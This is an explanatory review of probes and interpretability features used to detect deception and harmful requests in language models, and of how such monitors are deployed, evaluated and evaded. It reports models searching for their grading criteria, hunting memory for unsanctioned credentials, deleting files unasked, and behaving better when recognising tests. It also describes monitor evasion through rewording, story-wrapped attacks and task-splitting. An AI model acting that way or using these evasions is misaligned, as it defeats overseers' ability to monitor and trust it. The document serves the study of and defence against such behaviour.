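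One example suggests that the standard probe tracks whether the model obeys its instructions. The model plays a Boeing spokesperson and is encouraged to downplay safety problems, but it answers a question about the 737 MAX truthfully. The probe flagged this truthful answer as deceptive. Its AUROC on the dataset containing this example was 0.374, so it tended to rank honest answers as more deceptive than lies. A probe trained with instructions about outright lies classified the Boeing answer correctly.

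A probe can also fail on new scenarios even though its training data contain enough information to succeed. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained probes for Llama 3.1 8B on the role-play scenarios from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The AUROC was 0.706 for the trading bot's report to its manager and 0.606 for deliberate underperformance. They then used labelled examples from the new scenarios to search for a few of the training data's principal directions that would transfer better. Restricting the probes to about 15 such directions improved the two AUROCs by 0.22 and 0.23. The directions the original probe weighted most heavily didn't transfer well, as we'd expect if it relied on details of the role-play.

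### Whether the labels are right

All of these results depend on the examples labelled deceptive really being deceptive. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers currently lack examples they can label with confidence.

A model may give a false answer without trying to deceive. If researchers train a model to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice, it has probably learned a response to the name rather than a plan to mislead her. To show that the model is deceiving Alice, they would have to change what it believes about her and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

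A model that appears to deceive may also be writing fiction. In one test, a prompt casts the model as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded by describing the agent's posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. The trading-bot scenario is similarly ambiguous, because the model is playing a character called Alpha and may not be treating the manager as a real person.

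Finally, a prompt may change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues used a system prompt to tell Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, it rarely dropped that identity under ordinary questioning. Its claim to be Qwen may then be a sincere mistake, but a researcher who had asked about its identity without that prompt would label the claim a lie.

Some labels may be wrong simply because the answer key is wrong. One part of Liars' Bench labels an answer a lie if the model gets a hazardous multiple-choice question wrong under pressure but right otherwise. *Did you lie?* reports that a language model used to check the answer key disagreed with it on 34% of the examples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. Some of the supposed lies may therefore be correct answers.

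One reply is to study lies instead of deception, as Liars' Bench does. Researchers then don't need to identify the model's aim, but they still need to identify its belief, and they leave out deception by omission. Another reply is to label examples using the model's written reasoning. Smith and colleagues consider this sound for current models, which need written reasoning to carry out complex deception. But this method would label deception as honest if it didn't appear in the written reasoning, and a probe trained on such labels might detect only the act of writing about deception.

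Cooney, Africa and Irving offer the most developed reply. Earlier models trained to lie often didn't clearly hold the beliefs they denied, so the researchers trained 13 new models from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. One set takes the user to be a woman. When a model in this set translates the user's words into French, its written reasoning mentions her gender and it uses feminine forms, but if the user asks, it denies knowing her gender. The models also applied their beliefs about gender to new kinds of question, in 60% of cases for the older Qwen and 78% for the newer.

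On these models, probes did much worse than on lies requested in a prompt:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on lies and on honest answers, so 0.5 is chance. The AUROCs fell less, so the scores still contained some information that applying the thresholds discarded. The instruction-based probe did just as badly when a system prompt asked an ordinary Qwen model to hide the user's gender, so training can't be the main reason for its failure there. The Did-You-Lie probe still had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 in that test, so training probably explains its decline.

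A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained liars. The comparison favours this model, because *Did you lie?* kept only examples whose reasoning showed the hidden belief. Cooney and colleagues, like Smith and colleagues before them, describe a deeper problem, which is that such tests are circular. Researchers can prove that a model believes the opposite of what it says only if some method already exposes the lie, so every test consists of lies that at least one method can catch.

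Across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, the accuracy of all four detectors rose with a general measure of model capability, with rank correlations from 0.41 to 0.71. This trend covers only prompted lies, so more capable models may have clearer representations of dishonesty, or only of the instruction to lie.

### Instructed and spontaneous deception

Probes trained on simple, instructed deception may also detect deception that nobody asked for. Smith and colleagues accept this possibility but argue that nobody can confirm it for strategic deception without reliable examples. Researchers can still test the probes on models that mislead users without being instructed to, but the results so far conflict.

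*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports overall AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.98 for DolusChat detectors on two Llama models, but the detectors did much worse on spontaneous deception. Their AUROCs on spontaneous deceptive responses were between 0.53 and 0.72, compared with 0.90 to 1.00 for instructed deception. The overall AUROCs were still high because only 9% of the smaller model's deceptive test responses and 4% of the larger model's were spontaneous.

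Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, found much better transfer between the two kinds of deception in Llama 3.1 70B. The spontaneous cases came from scenarios that gave the model a reason to invent or omit something, and another language model judged whether it had done so. Probes trained on spontaneous deception detected instructed deception with an AUROC of 0.999, and the best result in the opposite direction was 0.918. When the probes also had to distinguish invention from omission, those trained on instructed deception correctly identified only 16% of spontaneous inventions.

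Luikham also tested steering. Probes detected deception best on response tokens, but steering worked best with mean differences taken from the last prompt token, where a probe for spontaneous deception had an AUROC of only 0.604. Adding the direction from instructed deception raised the judge's average score for invention on spontaneous prompts from 6 to 85 out of 100, while the direction from spontaneous deception raised it to 46.

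A likely explanation is that the last prompt token in the instructed data encodes the instruction itself, so adding the direction from that token would work much like telling the model to deceive. At this token, the instructed and spontaneous directions were nearly perpendicular, with cosines of 0.05 for invention and 0.01 for omission. In the response tokens, the cosines were 0.52 and 0.44, so the two kinds of deception seem to share something once the model is answering.

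Subtracting a direction can make a model more honest, but much of this effect may not be specific to deception. In spontaneous scenarios where Llama had invented something, subtracting the instructed direction made 97% of responses honest, subtracting the spontaneous direction made 86% honest, and subtracting random directions made 35% honest. There were few scenarios, but the gap between 35% and 86% is large enough to suggest that the instructed and spontaneous directions do more than disturb the model.

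### Whether models use a deception feature

None of these studies shows that a model uses a deception feature. Most only read activations, and Yoo and Skapars say they haven't tested whether their directions have a causal role. The earlier study that split a truth probe into sparse autoencoder features changed a model's answers, but those answers were choices between "True" and "False".

Luikham's steering experiment is the best causal evidence here. It shows that later layers respond more to these directions than to random ones. But Luikham steered at every token and across 14 layers, which may be quite unlike what happens when the model deceives spontaneously. At the token that gave the best steering directions, natural activations hardly distinguished spontaneous deception from honesty. In a small steering test by Al Zami and colleagues, persona directions made a model less likely to disclose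 a hidden fact, but this test has the same limitation.

A better test would swap the activations' components along the proposed direction between a lying run and an honest run of the same scenario. If the model uses the feature, the swap should make it more likely to lie in the honest run and less likely to lie in the lying run. Researchers would also have to check that the swap doesn't just change how closely the model follows instructions or stays in character.

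A model may have no single feature for deception. Smith and colleagues compare deception to a discovered attack in chess, where moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. A chess program can play such moves often without representing "discovered attack" anywhere, because each one results from its search for good moves. Similarly, different mechanisms could produce the various behaviors we call deception in a language model. Smith and colleagues expect this of the simpler, reflexive kinds. They also point out that a lie detector could work by detecting a byproduct of deception, such as a feature that marks statements as false regardless of who makes them.

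## When a correlate is enough and when a cause is needed

Whether a probe has to read something the model uses depends on the probe's purpose. Researchers use probes to flag cases for review, to explain why a model did something, to change what it does, and to argue that it doesn't do something. Only flagging can rely on correlation alone, and even then the correlation has to hold on the inputs the probe will be used on.

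### The barometer argument

A monitor can rely on any property that correlates with harmful requests or lies, even if the property doesn't cause them. A barometer is useful in the same way. Falling air pressure moves the needle and tends to bring bad weather, so the reading helps predict storms even though moving the needle by hand wouldn't change the weather.

A simple cost calculation supports this. Suppose reviewing a case costs c, and reviewing a bad case prevents a loss of L. If p is the probability that a case is bad given the probe's score, review is worthwhile when

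p × L > c

This formula doesn't include the reason scores and bad cases go together. A monitor can therefore use a weight vector that would be useless for editing. In the earlier two-entry example, the probe that classified every input correctly pointed 84 degrees away from the pattern.

If someone carries a barometer 300 metres up a hill, its reading falls by about 35 hectopascals, as much as in a severe storm, even though the weather hasn't changed. Probes for harmful intent and deception failed in a similar way on unseen datasets, where the property they detected no longer correlated with the target. People who want to misuse a model can also evade a monitor by rewording a request until the probe misses it.

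### Probes in deployed systems

Google DeepMind's work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks shows how much the choice of test inputs matters. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their findings informed the probes that Google now runs in its public Gemini products. They trained most of the probes without any long prompts, because including prompts of up to a million tokens made training 22 times as expensive. The tests did include long prompts, as well as attacks that another Gemini model had hidden inside stories:

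| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Story attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 14.2% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
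| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

The first probe missed nearly every long attack because a short request barely affects an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. If 100 tokens score 5 and the other 899,900 score −1, the average is −0.999. Using the highest moving average instead catches the request, but it also flags harmless prompts that contain a brief high-scoring stretch. This version flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

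Kramár and colleagues selected the windowed attention probe for further experiments. It passes each activation through a small neural network before scoring it, so its decision boundary isn't a hyperplane in activation space. Their main results are all error rates on different kinds of input, with no ablation or steering. Error rates are the right kind of evidence for a monitor, and they also show its weaknesses. The selected probe missed 42.5% of the story attacks, and Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

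A monitor can be useful even if most of its alarms are false. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is an attack. The selected probe missed 8.6% of short attacks and flagged 0.7% of short ordinary prompts, so a million prompts would produce about 91 correct alarms and 7,000 false ones. Only one alarm in 78 would be correct, which is too few to justify blocking users automatically. But a slower, more accurate check would only need to run on the flagged prompts, which are less than 1% of the traffic. Kramár and colleagues tested this arrangement by passing uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash. One combination had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although these estimates are highly uncertain.

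Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses a similar design. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes a probe that screens all traffic and passes on anything it flags as related to cybersecurity. A language model trained as a classifier then helps decide whether to block the conversation. Claude Fable 5 already had a two-stage screen of this kind, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*. The first-stage probe only has to detect a topic, so it matters much less here that it is hard to separate a dangerous topic from a harmful request with a probe.

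Anthropic tested how many harmful examples Fable 5.1's safeguards flagged, how often they blocked defensive coding, and how well they withstood attacks by outside testers. An automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan obtained useful information for 2 of 200 harmful or dual-use queries. These results are for the probe and the classifier together, so they don't show how accurate the probe is by itself. They also don't show whether the model uses the information the probe detects, but the safeguards can block attacks even if it doesn't.

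Developers also monitor models during training. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes a search through transcripts from post-training, the stage that turns a model trained to predict text into an assistant. Anthropic used sparse autoencoder features for concepts such as deception and unsafe behaviour instead of training probes. It flagged a transcript if a feature's highest activation was in the top 1% relative to a reference set.

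A Claude model then grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups in which a feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing fiction. People reviewed the most concerning groups. In one flagged transcript, the model was searching the file system for the criteria that would determine its grade. The reviewers could judge the behaviour itself, so a false alarm wasted little more than their time.

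### Explaining and changing behaviour

A correlation can't establish that a model did something because of a feature, since that claim means the model used the feature. In the April card, Anthropic combines correlation with steering to study destructive actions, such as deleting files without the user asking. The researchers cut transcripts off just before such an action and let an earlier version of Mythos Preview continue them, with and without steering.

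Steering towards positive emotions such as "peaceful" made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Steering towards negative emotions, or towards traits such as "perfectionist", had the opposite effect. Without steering, the same positive-emotion vectors were more active before destructive actions than at similar points where the model deliberated instead.

This is decent evidence for an explanation. The steering results show that later layers respond to these vectors, and the unsteered transcripts show that the vectors vary in the cases that need explaining. But the natural differences might be too small to change what the model does. Swapping in values from comparable transcripts would test more directly whether they are large enough.

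Developers who want to change a behaviour have to test the change itself, because a correlation may not show whether to amplify a feature or steer against it. In one session, Mythos Preview searched a running program's memory for credentials it hadn't been given, while a feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active. Amplifying this feature made the model search less, often because it refused to continue. Steering against it also reduced the searching, but the model then tried to complete the task by ordinary means. In some other settings, moderate amplification made misbehaviour more common, and stronger amplification caused refusals.

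Anthropic suggests that such features represent both the forbidden action and its badness. At low strength, the feature would make the action more salient, and at high strength its negative connotation would trigger a refusal. Whatever the explanation, a developer who tested only one strength could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the others.

In one respect, changing a behaviour requires less evidence than explaining it. A developer can use a direction that the model normally doesn't use if pushing along it reliably prevents a harmful action and has acceptable side effects.

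### Arguing that a behaviour is absent

A silent probe is evidence that a behaviour is absent only to the extent that the probe would have responded if the behaviour had been present. Let π be the share of prompts that are attacks, m the share of attacks the probe misses, and f the share of harmless prompts it flags. The chance that an unflagged prompt is an attack is

πm / (πm + (1 − π)(1 − f))

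Suppose one prompt in ten is an attack. Given the selected Gemini probe's error rates on short prompts, a prompt it does not flag has about a 1% chance of being an attack. If the attacks are hidden in stories, that chance is about 4.5%. When the linear probe that averages over all tokens does not flag a long prompt, the chance stays at about 10%, so the missing flag is almost no evidence that the prompt is safe.

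The argument's strength therefore depends on the probe's miss rate for the behaviour that someone wants to rule out. If there are no known examples of that behaviour, nobody can measure the rate, and the argument needs a reason to believe that the behaviour can't occur without the property the probe reads. Ablation can support this if removing the property stops the behaviour in known cases, but a model may produce the same behaviour in another way in other cases.

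Even a perfect detector of harmful requests can miss an attack that contains no harmful request. The testing company Trajectory Labs found this when it tried to use Fable 5.1 to build exploits for known software vulnerabilities. In ten sessions, its testers split the task into requests that each looked defensive or educational, and Fable 5.1 answered them. In four of those sessions, the testers obtained a working exploit with the help of a weaker model. The overall goal never appeared in Fable 5.1's conversations, so finding no harmful request there didn't rule out that someone was using it for an attack.

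Anthropic draws a more modest conclusion from inactive features in a case from April. An early version of Mythos Preview had been told not to read certain database records, but it wrote a search query that was too broad, and the results included the answer to its task. No concerning features were active when it wrote the query, which Anthropic takes as a sign that this was an accident. The conclusion is reasonable because features associated with cheating became strongly active once the answer appeared, which shows they could respond in this transcript. However, the model might also be able to write a deliberately broad query without activating them.

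Causal tests are especially important when developers want to argue that a model's good behaviour in evaluations will continue outside them. A model might behave well partly because it recognises that it is being evaluated. Anthropic translated Mythos Preview's activations into text and found signs of this recognition, which the model usually didn't mention in its output. Counting these cases doesn't show whether the recognition affects behaviour.

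Anthropic suppressed vectors associated with recognising tests in an earlier version of the model. The model became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful instructions, while deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. So some of its good behaviour in the tests probably depended on recognising them. The small change in deception is weaker evidence that deception doesn't depend on recognising tests, because the model may still recognise them in other ways after a few vectors are suppressed.

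### Whether causal features are more stable

A probe that reads a causal feature might keep working when a probe for a byproduct fails, because the model's behaviour depends on the causal feature. Jayabahu's game gives this some support, since the probe fitted on ally trials seemed to keep tracking the model's upcoming answer on rival trials. But Jayabahu didn't test whether the probe's direction was causal, and a probe that tracks the model's output can fail as a truth monitor when that output is false.

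The expected advantage is also limited because a feature's effect can depend on context, as Shafran and Geva's steering experiments showed. Further training can also change the effect by changing the layers that read the feature. Anthropic studied how misaligned actions changed during Mythos Preview's post-training and found that "the causal effects of individual features often changed". It also struggled to find a clear relationship between a feature's effect in steering experiments and the change in how active the feature was. In some cases, Anthropic instead traced a change in behaviour to training data that had reinforced very similar actions.

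The information that can be read from a model is sometimes more stable than a direction's causal effects. On the same text, emotion vectors had mostly similar activations in the pretrained and final versions of Mythos Preview, although vectors for rigour became more active. This comparison is only suggestive, because the finding about causal effects involved different directions, and a vector with similar activations may not still predict the same behaviour. He, Sel and colleagues' experiment with ciphers is better evidence that a monitor can keep working after further training.

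Being causal can plausibly make a feature either more or less stable, because training adjusts a network through the network's effect on the output. If no later layer reads a direction, training puts no direct pressure on it, though it may drift as other parts of the network change. If later layers do read it, training will tend to preserve it when it helps and may weaken or reroute it when it leads to penalised behaviour. Safety training is therefore particularly likely to change a feature that causes misbehaviour.

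Training a model against a probe can also change what the probe reads, and Anthropic says that it never used its features directly as a training signal. After any further training, developers need to measure a monitor's error rates again, and researchers need to repeat the interventions behind a causal claim. The evidence they need depends on the purpose:

| Purpose | Evidence required |
|---|---|
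| Flagging cases for review | Acceptable rates of missed cases and false alarms on the inputs the monitor will meet, including attempts to evade it |
| Explaining a behaviour | The feature differs between cases with and without the behaviour, and swapping in its natural values changes the behaviour as predicted |
| Changing a behaviour | The edit has the intended effect on new inputs at the strength used, works better than random edits with similar side effects, and does acceptable damage to other behaviour |
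| Arguing that a behaviour is absent | The probe rarely misses known cases of the behaviour, and there is good reason to believe that the behaviour can't occur without the property it reads |
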